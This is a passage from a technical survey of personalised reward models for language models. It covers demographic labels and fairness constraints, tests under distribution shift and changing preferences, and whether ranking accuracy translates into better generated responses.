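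If members of a demographic group had similar tastes, a reward model could use a new user's group in place of their past choices, but the evidence is discouraging. Raj tested whether six attributes of PRISM participants (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency) could explain the slope and offset that PEBS fits for each rater. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining link was between gender and offset, with gender explaining 1.8% of the variance. In a sample of half men and half women, that would be an average gap of roughly 3 points on the 100-point slider. A random member of the more generous gender would have a higher offset than a random member of the other only about 58% of the time.

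Offsets don't affect rankings, so this is indirect evidence about preferences. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction directly, though on ratings of single texts. It used five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use. They gave it the text alone or with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

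On new texts rated by people seen in training, the four attributes improved predictions, and the identification number improved them much more. For people not seen in training, neither made a noticeable difference. Orlikowski and colleagues then split the people seen in training by how common their combination of attributes was. The gains were largest for people whose combination was unique, with no consistent gain for people who shared theirs with many others. The model had used the attributes to identify individual people and had learned little about the groups.

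Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting finding by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographic information improved predictions and identification numbers did not. But the main result explains how a test on known users can make demographics look useful when they would not help with a new user.

Adding a group label to a reward model's prompt doesn't work well either. In her 2025 experiments, Elle put descriptions such as "I was born as a female" before each question. This rarely brought the scores closer to the described group's opinions, and most models did better without the description. Labels also leave out a lot about a person. One method in *PRISM-X* receives only demographic data about each user. For one participant, the data describe a retired man aged 55 to 64 with a vocational education. His own statement of his preferences is about the value of people working together, which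 couldn't be inferred from the data.

### Why audits still need the labels

An attribute can explain almost none of the variation in accuracy between individuals and still identify a group that a model serves badly. Suppose a model is on average five points less accurate for a tenth of users than for everyone else, and its measured accuracy for each user has a standard deviation of 15 points across all users. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variance, so it would be nearly useless for predicting the model's accuracy for one person, but the group as a whole still gets a model that is five points less accurate.

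Dialect, scarce data or the way researchers recruited participants can leave a group worse off even if its tastes are not unusual. Recruitment may explain why Verhoeven and colleagues found the choices of less educated annotators harder to predict. Developers can therefore leave demographic labels out of the model's input and still use them to evaluate it.

### Fairness constraints in training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, use the labels during training as well. Their method, FARO, fits a reward model to PRISM participants' choices while limiting how far it may treat groups differently:

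minimise over the model, maximise over λ ≥ 0: loss on choices + λ × (violation of the constraint)

The penalty λ grows for as long as the model breaks the constraint. FARO offers three constraints, all based on the probability that the model gives to the response a person actually chose:

- Demographic parity requires the average of this probability to be about the same in every group. It is close to requiring equal accuracy, so it corresponds to a prediction test.
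- Equalised odds requires equal averages separately for the pairs that the model gets right and the pairs it gets wrong.
- Counterfactual fairness requires equal averages among people who share another attribute, such as age, that may legitimately affect the answer.

Equalised odds, as the paper defines it, permits large gaps in accuracy between groups. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one group's pairs and 60% of another's. It still meets the constraint perfectly if, in both groups, its average probability is 0.7 on the pairs it gets right and 0.4 on those it gets wrong.

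Choi and colleagues evaluated FARO mainly with scoring tests. One of these, BBQ, asks questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In its ambiguous questions, the context doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that it is unknown. The table gives the bias score on these questions, where zero means no bias:

| Language model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
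|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, while accuracy on the same questions changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 points. But the baseline is the original language model, not a reward model trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM training itself. The differences in results between constraints are better evidence that the constraints have an effect, because the rest of the training was the same.

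FARO reduced the violation of each constraint, but the main results don't include how accuracy changed for each group, so they leave the prediction test unanswered. A model can satisfy demographic parity by becoming less certain about the choices of the group it used to predict best, which would be levelling down. FARO also trains one shared model, which still cannot satisfy every group when they want different responses to the same prompt. The same penalty could be added to a personalised model's training, where making accuracy equal need not reduce it for any group.

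### Small and intersecting groups

A model can treat men and women equally on average, and every ethnic group equally on average, while failing women of one ethnicity. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found this kind of dependence in reward models for images. Using sets of portraits meant to differ only in race or gender, it showed that scores depended on race, on gender and on the combination of the two. (The portraits often differed in other ways too, such as earrings, facial hair or background.)

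Combining demographic attributes quickly produces many small groups. Five age bands, two genders, four levels of education and five regions make 200 groups, and PRISM's 1,396 participants would average about seven per group. Choi and colleagues reduce the computation by comparing every other group with one reference group, which takes 199 comparisons instead of 19,900. This sets a looser limit on the differences between groups, since two groups that are each within 2 points of the reference can be 4 points apart.

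Methods such as FARO do not make up for having too few people in a group. FARO's theoretical guarantee includes an error term proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the size of the smallest group and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 samples and δ at 0.05, the square root is 0.17. Unless the unstated constant in front of it is small, the guarantee allows gaps of many percentage points. Evaluators can choose in advance a few combinations of demographic traits for which they have reason to expect harm, and recruit enough people to test them.

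### Missing labels and privacy

Participants in a paid study give their demographic details in a survey, but most chatbot users never state their education or ethnicity. Those who do may differ from those who don't, so an audit should report results separately for users without demographic labels.

Inferring missing demographic labels can hide the harm that an audit is meant to find. Suppose that a reward model is 70% accurate for one group and 50% accurate for another of equal size, and that a classifier assigns people to the right group 65% of the time. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's accuracy, the inferred groups will have accuracies of 63% and 57%, reducing the measured gap from 20 points to 6.

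Even 65% may be optimistic for some attributes. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify PRISM participants' groups from a language model's internal state after it had read one of their conversations. With Gemma, the classifiers beat the baselines for most attributes, but their F1 scores generally stayed below 0.3. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed group members and false matches. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to detect.

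Collecting real labels creates a privacy risk, as the results of Orlikowski and colleagues illustrate. If a model can use four ordinary attributes to tell individuals apart, anyone who holds the data can use them to identify a person. A result for a group of three people may also reveal how one of them behaves. One solution is to store the labels separately from the model and its training data, release only group averages, and withhold results for very small groups.

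### Stereotyping through a user's history

A personalised model may respond to a user's demographic group even if it isn't given a group label. If the user's history contains a name, a dialect or a mention of grandchildren, the model can treat the user as a typical member of some group instead of learning from their choices.

Predicting a user's preferences from a guess about their demographic group can fail because the guess may be wrong or the user may not be typical of the group. Suppose that 60% of older users and 40% of younger users want simple answers. A model with accurate data on everyone's age that followed the majority in each group would be right for 60% of users. If it had to guess age and was correct only 65% of the time, it would be right for 53%, barely better than chance. A few of the user's own choices between simple and detailed answers would probably be a better guide.

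Group information can also bring out a model's existing prejudice. When Elle added demographic descriptions to prompts in the 2025 study, two of the five reward models tested for this became more likely to prefer stereotyped sentences, one became less likely, and two changed little.

An evaluator can look for stereotyping by changing the demographic cue in a user's history, keeping the user's choices the same, and checking whether the ranking of new responses changes. One kind of cue is not enough, because *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of cue can change the conclusion. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares names, explicit statements and real PRISM conversations as signals of the same attribute. Real conversations are the most natural cue but the hardest to interpret, because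 they also differ in topic, which may be a good reason for the ranking to change.

Evaluators can also test without artificial histories by finding the people in each group whose past choices go against the group's usual preference. The pairs used to find these people should be left out of the scoring. A model that learns from individuals should help them at least as much as it helps typical members, since the shared model is likely to serve them worse. If they gain less than typical members, or lose accuracy, the model is probably relying on the group's usual preference.

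## New topics, new response sources and changing preferences

Researchers usually draw their training and test pairs from one dataset, even when they test on new users. Those users ask about much the same subjects as the training users, read answers from the same language models and come from the same recruitment drive. Once a reward model is in use, any of this can change, and so can a person's preferences. These distribution shifts need separate tests, because a model can perform well under one and fail under another.

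| Shift | Leave out of training and adaptation | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | every pair about certain subjects | those subjects |
| New response sources | every pair with a response from certain language models | responses from those models |
| New population | everyone from one country or dataset | people from that country or dataset |
| Changing preferences | each user's later choices | those later choices |

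Accuracy may fall on the new pairs because they are harder, rather than because of the shift. Suppose a reward model is 66% accurate on familiar subjects and 60% accurate on medicine. If a second model, trained on the same number of pairs but including some on medicine, gets only 62% on the same medical questions, then the shift accounts for two points of the six-point gap and the difficulty of the questions for the other four. Each test therefore needs two training sets of equal size and a single set of test pairs. The shared model has to go through the same procedure, or the test can't show whether personalisation makes a model more sensitive to the shift.

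### New topics

Evaluators can leave a subject out of all the training data, or only out of the adaptation pairs of the user they are testing. The second test is closer to everyday use, where the model's shared parts have been trained on many medical questions but a particular user has never asked one. Evaluators could already run this kind of test with PRISM by adapting a model to a participant's other conversations and then testing it on the ones about controversial subjects.

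Personal parameters are especially vulnerable to a change of topic, because they are fitted to a few pairs that cover few topics. Suppose that users choose numbered lists 80% of the time for recipes but only 30% of the time for personal advice, and that Ben chooses like everyone else. His five adaptation pairs are all about recipes, and he picks the list in four of them. A method that fits a single weight for lists will predict that Ben prefers them on every topic. On new recipe questions it will be right 80% of the time, the same as a shared model that has learned how tastes vary by topic. On personal advice it will be right 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the shared model. The weight reflects the topic of Ben's questions rather than a difference between him and other users, and testing on more recipes would not reveal this.

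Style can mislead a method in the same way. If Ben's preferred answers were all accurate and all came from a language model that writes at length, five pairs can't show whether he likes accuracy or length.

Methods that add a personal correction to a shared score are less exposed to this problem, because the shared score already predicts that people prefer lists for recipes. But Ben would still pick the list in all five pairs about a third of the time, and the correction would then favour lists on every subject. Eldagla and colleagues blame this kind of noise for the 1.2 points their method lost when it adapted to five pairs.

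Some preferences depend on the topic. P-GenRM writes a new scoring rubric for each request. For one PRISM participant, its rubric for a question about music rewarded specific, usable suggestions, while its rubric for a question about moral responsibility also rewarded exploring several viewpoints. If a user's past choices don't help predict what they prefer on a new topic, a personalised model can do no better than fall back on the shared score.

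There is little direct evidence on how personalised reward models handle new topics. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports strong results for a personalised reward model on genres of writing that were absent from its training data, and interprets this as a sign that the model learned principles of personal preference and not just topics. A model that had become better at judging writing in general would also do better on new genres, so the personalised model needs to be compared with a shared model trained on the same data. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) describes each user by an average topic profile and an embedding of their writing style. Such profiles could help to show whether a method has mistaken a user's topics for their tastes, which has probably happened to some extent if the topics predict the weights fitted for that user.

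### New response sources

Developers often replace their language models, and training against a reward model also changes the responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other responses can be misleading.

Verhoeven and colleagues provide detailed evidence that reward models rely on who wrote a response. They trained 25 shared reward models on PRISM and another 25 on the English part of *Community Alignment*, each on a different subset of users. Every user's pairs were in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. For each pair, they calculated

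memorisation = average probability of the user's choice under the 20 models trained on that user − average probability under the other five.

If the two averages are 0.85 and 0.60, memorisation is 0.25. A high value means the models can fit a choice after training on it but can't predict it for an unseen user.

To find out which pairs have high memorisation, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled every response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotion, and added the datasets' information about users and response writers. A small neural network predicted each pair's memorisation from these features, explaining 39% of the variation on PRISM and about a third on *Community Alignment*. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to compare the features' contributions.

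On PRISM, which language models wrote the two responses contributed most, averaging 0.45 on the study's scale. The gap between the user's two ratings contributed 0.25, and length and complexity 0.20. The reward models were never given the language models' names, so they must have learned each one's style. They ranked the 21 language models much as the participants did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. This shortcut works well within PRISM except when a user prefers a response from a generally unpopular language model. On such pairs, the reward models did substantially worse for unseen users and only moderately worse for users they had been trained on.

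The reward models also relied on length. When they could fit a PRISM choice but not predict it, the chosen answer was often very short, sometimes a single word.

These results show associations and do not establish causes. By itself, the writers' identity explained only 2% of the variation in memorisation, compared with 21% for the rating gap, so it seems to matter mainly in combination with other features. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained for three passes to study memorisation, although accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one pass (65% on PRISM, compared with 63% after three). A smaller experiment with a model three times the size led to the same conclusions.

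The study covers only shared models, but personalisation creates another way for a model to take this shortcut. A personalised model could learn that Ana likes one writer's style, which would make it more accurate on her other PRISM pairs but would be no use once that writer is retired.

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out particular response writers or user groups when testing. On PRISM, an evaluator could hold out five of the 21 writers. If every pairing of writers were equally common, 57% of opening-turn pairs would involve only familiar writers, 38% would match a familiar writer with a held-out one, and 5% would match two held-out writers. Pairs of two held-out writers give the cleanest test because the model can't rely on a familiar style, but they are so scarce that the evaluator would have to repeat the experiment with different writers held out. The evaluator must also remove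 from the training data any conversation that a held-out writer continued, because its later turns contain that writer's text. *Community Alignment* can't be used for this test because one language model wrote all its responses.

Changing the prompts and the responses separately shows which change makes a reward model perform worse. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) did this for shared reward models by changing the language of the prompt, the response or both. The same design would work for topics and response sources.

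### The second recruitment wave

On *Community Alignment*, where every response has the same writer, the user's attributes contributed more to memorisation than any other factor except how much annotators agreed about a response. This was mostly because performance dropped on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. The study measures this drop by its contribution within the regression rather than by accuracy, so it doesn't show how many more of these annotators' choices the models got wrong.

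Education and recruitment are almost impossible to separate in this data. These are the shares of the roughly 770 users in each category, with approximate head counts:

| Education | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| At most secondary | 2% (about 15 people) | 13% (about 100) |
| Some post-secondary | 6% (about 45) | 1% (about 8) |
| Graduate or higher | 79% (about 610) | none |

An evaluator would isolate the effect of education by comparing people with different levels of education within one wave, and the effect of recruitment by comparing people with the same education across waves. Either comparison relies on the 15 people in the first wave or the eight in the second, and no statistical adjustment can make up for such small numbers.

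Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorise the trait itself through these users' prompts and choices. Inconsistent choices could produce the same pattern. If people in the second wave chose less consistently, perhaps because they found the task or the software harder, the models could still memorise their choices but could not predict those of unseen users. Each training subset also contained about four fifths of the users, so the models had learned from many other people in the same group. If the group shared a distinctive taste, some of what the models learned should have carried over to its unseen members. Asking people from both waves to repeat some of their judgements would help to show whether the second wave had different preferences or chose less consistently.

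### New populations and new datasets

The best way to test a reward model on a new population is to change the people and keep almost everything else the same. The English part of *Community Alignment* has about 430 users in India and 340 in the United States, who all used the same task design and judged responses from the same language model. An evaluator could train one reward model on 170 Americans and another on 170 Indians, then test both on the remaining Indians. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* trains and evaluates reward models on PRISM participants from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. It compares a global model with versions fine-tuned for each country, which measures the value of local data but doesn't leave any country out of training.

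Moving to a different dataset changes the results much more. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the population direction, the shared part of their reward model, on PRISM and tested it on *Community Alignment*. It did about four points worse there than the off-the-shelf model, which it had beaten by about four points on PRISM's own held-out pairs. It also did almost 11 points worse than a population direction fitted on *Community Alignment*.

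New people alone are unlikely to explain the loss of almost 11 points between PRISM and *Community Alignment*. In another experiment, the same team divided 941 *Community Alignment* users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. One half's direction predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, only 0.2 points below the other half's own direction. PRISM and *Community Alignment* also differ in the participants' countries, the subjects, the response sources and the way of recording a choice, and comparing the two datasets doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the loss.

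The transfer was partial. Scores from the two datasets' directions had a correlation of 0.61, so they agreed about many responses. The experiment used one random split, tested transfer from one dataset to the other but not the reverse, and left out the personal terms, which had added nothing on either dataset.

P-GenRM faced a similar mixture of changes. Zhang and colleagues trained it on PRISM and Chatbot Arena data, then tested it on LaMP-QA, a set of questions from the StackExchange websites. LaMP-QA has no record of which responses its users prefer, so the researchers had to construct one:

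1. Six language models answered each question.
2. Three AI judges scored the answers against criteria that LaMP-QA derives from the user's own description of what they need.
3. The total scores produced a ranking of the six models, which served as the correct answer.
4. Each reward model received three of the user's past interactions, scored the same answers and produced its own ranking of the six.

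The measure was Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order:

| Reward model | Arts | Personal life | Society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-GenRM, 8 billion parameters | 0.543 | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.543 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| SynthesizeMe, 8 billion | 0.486 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.581 |

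P-GenRM's overall lead over Qwen3 is the smallest this test can measure. With six models, Spearman's correlation is 1 − D/35, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. D is always even, so the correlation changes in steps of 2/35, or about 0.057. P-GenRM is one step ahead of Qwen3 on two subjects and one step behind on the third, so its net lead is one step. Even its best result, 0.714, would be matched or beaten about 7% of the time if the six models were ranked at random.

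A shared reward model with no personalisation would also score well on this test if it recognised the better language models, because the rankings combine the answers to many users' questions. Two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the six models being ranked. The result suggests that P-GenRM's scoring still works roughly as well as a much larger model's on unfamiliar material, but it provides little evidence of whether P-GenRM predicts what individual users want.

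### Preferences that change over time

A test for changing preferences should use each user's most recent choices as the test pairs. One copy of the model adapts to the user's oldest choices, and another adapts to the same number of choices made shortly before the test pairs. If the second copy is more accurate, the old choices have become less useful for predicting what the user prefers now.

*WASP* (2026) applied this design to what people write. It gave a language model some of a user's earlier texts, either product reviews or paper abstracts, and measured how well the model predicted that user's later texts. The most recent texts helped most and the oldest least. On one dataset, the oldest texts' advantage over texts from a different user was about half that of the most recent texts, and on the other it was 7%. Users may have started writing about other subjects, so this is not evidence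 that their preferences between responses change as fast.

Interests seem fairly stable. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 cases in which a person engaged with one category of content over time. In 77% the interest kept returning, in 13% it faded and in 8% it was new and growing. A new interest, such as gardening, doesn't imply a new preference about responses, such as wanting shorter answers.

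When people choose between responses, random inconsistency can look like a change in preference. Someone who follows a fixed taste in 75% of choices will reverse 37.5% of them when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days. Choices they had first marked as only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped this category from their model tests. A study of changing preferences should therefore repeat the choices after a short interval to set a baseline, and count only the additional reversals after several months.

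Simulated histories avoid this problem because the researchers decide when a preference changes. *HorizonBench* (2026) generates six months of conversations and offers the user's outdated preference as one of the wrong answers. A model that picks it has probably learned the old preference and failed to update, which is a different fault from never having learned it.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, simulated changing preferences in PRISM. They kept 5,011 turns in which a participant had rated four responses and the ratings clearly differed. After training a small reward model on half of each user's data, they reversed all of some users' ratings, so that the best response became the worst. The system then picked one response at a time and received only that response's rating.

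PEARL, their method, picks the response with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 × recent error for this user × uncertainty about this response.

If recent predictions for Chloe have been off by 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.1, the response gets a bonus of 0.12. With an error of 0.05, the bonus is only 0.02. The system thus experiments mainly on users it has been getting wrong. After a surprisingly bad prediction, it also becomes less certain about responses with similar features, but keeps its confidence about the others. The table gives the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

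| Users with reversed ratings | Random choice | Model without updates | Updates, no experimenting | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

A model that never updates does worse than random choice once three quarters of users have reversed their preferences. Its pairwise accuracy would also fall below chance. If a model ranks 65% of a user's pairs correctly, it ranks 35% correctly after that user's preferences reverse, so its overall accuracy would be 50% with half of users reversed and 42.5% with three quarters reversed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested a version of MRM with fixed basis rewards. It scored 0.554 with half of users reversed, barely above random choice, though its designers did not intend it for this task.

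PEARL's recovery took much more feedback than the participants gave. The figures in the table come after ten passes through the same interactions, and users had only about three interactions each. After one pass with half of users reversed, PEARL scored 0.544 and random choice scored 0.541. When the researchers changed the ratings gradually over three passes, PEARL again beat the version that doesn't experiment, 0.641 to 0.605. But a version without the selective loss of confidence reached 0.639, so that part of the method made little difference.

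Reversing every rating is also an unrealistic way to simulate a person's changing preferences. PEARL is motivated by the idea that people change in some respects and not in others. For example, someone who used to want concise answers might start to want detail but still care about accuracy. A user with reversed ratings would instead prefer the answers they used to rate lowest, including any that were wrong or incoherent. The experiment shows how much damage a drastic change would do, but it doesn't measure how often real users change.

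### Comparing losses by group

PEARL's results also show how an average can hide a loss. With half of users reversed, the method beat the version that doesn't experiment by 0.04 on average. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also report regret, the difference between the best available rating and the rating of the chosen response:

| Users | Updates, no experimenting | PEARL | Change in regret |
|---|---|---|---|
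| Reversed | 0.355 | 0.227 | −0.128 |
| Unchanged | 0.190 | 0.240 | +0.050 |

The people whose preferences stayed the same got worse responses, by the equivalent of five points on PRISM's 100-point slider. Elsewhere the paper describes the methods as performing similarly for these users, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many people's preferences really change.

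The same comparison works for any shift and any grouping. For each group, an evaluator calculates the personalisation gain on familiar data and again under the shift. In this invented example, 85% of users have common preferences and 15% have rare ones:

| | Shared, familiar | Personalised, familiar | Shared, new topics | Personalised, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 68% | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |
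| Minority | 60% | 68% | 57% | 55.5% |
| All users | 66.8% | 69.7% | 63.8% | 65.7% |

Overall, the personalised model loses four points on new topics and still beats the shared model by 1.9. But the majority loses 2.5 points and the minority 12.5, which turns the minority's gain of eight points into a loss of 1.5. A model that lost four points for everybody would have the same average. One reason to expect this uneven pattern is that people with rare preferences need the largest personal corrections, so they have the most to lose if those corrections depend on the original topics.

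These comparisons need a lot of data because a change in gain is the difference between two gains, each with its own sampling error. If the familiar and shifted pairs are independent, each condition needs twice as many pairs to measure the change as precisely as a single gain. For a two-point margin, that means about 6,200 familiar pairs and 6,200 shifted pairs per group, before allowing for clustering by user.

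Several combinations appear to be untested, although a thorough search might turn up exceptions:

- the personalisation gain by demographic group under any of the four shifts
- the gain for real users with rare preferences on new topics
- any personalised reward model on response writers held out of PRISM
- the gain on the early and late choices of the same real people, months apart

Verhoeven and colleagues come closest to the first, but they used shared models, and one group's education can't be separated from how it was recruited. Researchers could test the third on the existing PRISM data. The fourth needs new data, because people would have to come back and choose again.

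## Whether better preference prediction produces better and safer responses

More accurate preference prediction, on familiar or new topics, helps users only if the reward model's scores can guide a language model as it writes and the resulting text suits the person who asked. A reward model that ranks finished responses well can still fail at either step. A response that pleases its reader may also be wrong or unsafe.

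### From ranking responses to guiding generation

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested personalised methods at each step. They argue that training a policy for every user costs too much and that best-of-n is too slow, which leaves reward-guided decoding. Their version takes the language model's most probable next tokens (words or parts of words) and scores each one by combining the model's probability for that token with the reward for the text so far, including the token. It adds the highest-scoring token to the text and repeats.

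Scoring a partial response is harder than ranking finished ones, because the reward model was trained only on complete answers. Suppose it has learned that Ana likes answers that end with a practical tip. It can rank two finished answers correctly, but its score after the first four words may not be useful, because the tip would come only at the end.

Rezk and colleagues therefore measure policy accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the combined decoding score is higher for the response the user preferred. The baseline is the accuracy of the language model's own probabilities, with no reward added. These are some of their results on Reddit TL;DR with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters:

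| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Small network for each user, averaged for newcomers | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Shared reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| Language model alone | – | 64.6% |

LoRe was the only method that beat the language model alone. With every other method, adding the reward made the decoding score less accurate at identifying the preferred response.

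Rezk and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare how the two kinds of accuracy rank the methods. Tau is the share of method pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On TL;DR, tau was 0.31 with the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 with the two larger ones. A tau of 0.08 means that the method with the more accurate reward model also had the higher policy accuracy in only about 54% of pairs.

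Only eight methods had both figures, though, so the data cannot rule out a moderate link. With that few methods, tau would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.29 even if the two rankings were unrelated. The TL;DR preference labels also probably came from a rule rather than from real people's choices. Rezk and colleagues describe these preferences as binary and stylistic, and one method predicted 87% of them, far above the accuracies of about 69% that Cai and colleagues measured on real annotators' choices.

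On PRISM, which has real users, the shared reward model was right on 77.9% of test pairs and the personalised ones on 53% to 74%. In policy accuracy, however, VPL was slightly ahead of the shared model at two of the four language model sizes. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 139 pairs, one for each unseen user. If so, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, which is more than VPL's largest lead of 1.9 points.

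### Comparing the output with what users wrote

Policy accuracy is still measured on responses that are already written. To test the text a system generates, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' own papers. In each preference pair, the preferred response is the author's real title, and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper by someone else. At test time, the system reads an abstract from an unseen user and writes a title, which Rezk and colleagues compare with the real one.

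The rejected responses were at first AI-written titles, but a simple classifier could detect which titles a machine had written. Using human-written titles solved that problem, but the rejected title now belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often reject it because it doesn't fit the abstract, without any information about the author's taste. This probably explains why the shared model was 85% accurate and no personalised model beat it.

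The main measure of output quality was ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap between the words of two texts from 0 to 100. These results are for a language model of 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Shared, reward averaged over all tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
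| Reward factorisation (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| No reward | – | – | 45.5 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The shared model and LoRe differ by almost 20 points in accuracy, but their titles are equally close to the authors' own. The shared variant with the best policy accuracy produced much worse titles. Across all methods, the correlation between either kind of accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every model size.

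Rezk and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy does not predict the quality of the output. But the guidance may have hardly changed the output. The ROUGE-1 scores of LoRe and the shared model differ by at most 0.03 at all four language model sizes, which would be very unlikely if the two reward models had led to different titles. If both left nearly every word unchanged, the experiment shows that this form of guidance was weak. A stronger form might still benefit from a more accurate reward model.

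Putting examples in the prompt worked better than reward-guided methods with the larger language models. Examples retrieved for their similarity to the new abstract scored about 1.5 points below the best reward-guided method with models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but 1.7 points above it with 3 billion and 2.9 points above it with 7 billion. The paper's text gives the lead as 3 to 5 points, which is more than its tables show. Some of the gain may come from showing the model what titles in the field look like. Testing examples from a different author in the same field would show how much of the gain depends on using the author's own titles.

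There are other reasons not to generalise too far. Seven billion parameters is small by current standards, and a title is about ten words, while a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs. Word overlap is also a poor measure of satisfaction. If an author wrote "How cities cope with floods" and the system wrote "Urban responses to floods", the ROUGE-1 score would be 22, even though the author might have been happy with either.

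### Why a reward model cannot judge its own output

Rezk and colleagues also calculated how often each reward model scored its own guided output above the unguided output. The shared model scored its guided output higher 99.9% of the time, at every language model size. LoRe produced titles equally close to the authors' own, but scored its guided output higher only about 74% of the time. Neither figure measures whether users would notice an improvement.

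Testing responses with the same reward model that guided decoding is circular, because decoding has already searched for text that the model scores highly. A reward model that gave random scores would do well on this test. Suppose it picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses and then compares that response with a new one. The chosen response has the highest of 16 random scores, so it would beat the new one 16 times out of 17 (94%), even though the user receives a response picked at random.

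Using a different reward model as the judge helps only if the two models make different errors. Models trained on the same pairs may both score long answers too highly, for example. Judgements from the user, or comparison with something the user wrote, avoid this problem.

### How *Personalized RewardBench* tests the link

*Personalized RewardBench* was designed to predict how well a reward model will guide a policy. Its 2,830 questions, each from a different user, come from LaMP-QA, which Zhang and colleagues also used to test P-GenRM. Each question comes with about five points the user wants covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred response that covers these points and a rejected one that avoids them. Human annotators rated both from 1 to 5. For meeting the user's needs, the preferred responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9, and the rejected ones about 1.5.

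The two responses were meant to be equally good in other respects, and they nearly are, but annotators rated the preferred responses 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness. A reward model can therefore identify some of the preferred responses by general quality alone.

Gemini 3 Flash achieved the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.9%. Like the other models in the main comparison, it did not see the user's profile, so this figure measures how often a sensible guess about people in general matches what one person wants. When the same model received the user's actual list of needs, its accuracy rose to 98–99%, so the pairs are easy for a judge that knows the user's needs.

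Personalised reward models have not closed this gap. With a base model of 8 billion parameters, adding a profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. But the highest accuracy with a profile was 70.5%, slightly below the 71.2% that a plain Bradley-Terry model reached without a profile on a smaller base model.

The researchers used six shared reward models to guide a language model with half a billion parameters. Each reward model was used to pick the best of 16 responses from that model and, separately, to train it. Another language model judged how well the resulting responses met each user's needs. The reward models' ranking by benchmark accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16 and 0.37 with their ranking after training. For two older sets of personalised preference pairs, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

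Six models are too few to support the paper's claim that its benchmark is a faithful predictor. Random rankings would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The researchers respond that each model's accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the accuracies precise, but it doesn't make up for having only six models to rank.

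Better preference prediction did not reliably produce better responses. One of the six models, the smallest InternLM2, averaged 54% on the benchmark, barely better than guessing, yet its guidance produced the second-best responses under both procedures. Training also carried a risk, as two of the six trained policies met users' needs less often than the untrained policy did. The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing stopped the policy from moving towards strange text that happened to score well.

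The benchmark has only one question per user, so it cannot measure accuracy for an individual or show how that accuracy grows with feedback. Methods that learn from a user's earlier choices had to be rebuilt to work from a profile. All six reward models in the output test were shared across users, so the test does not show whether a personalised model would have produced better responses.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

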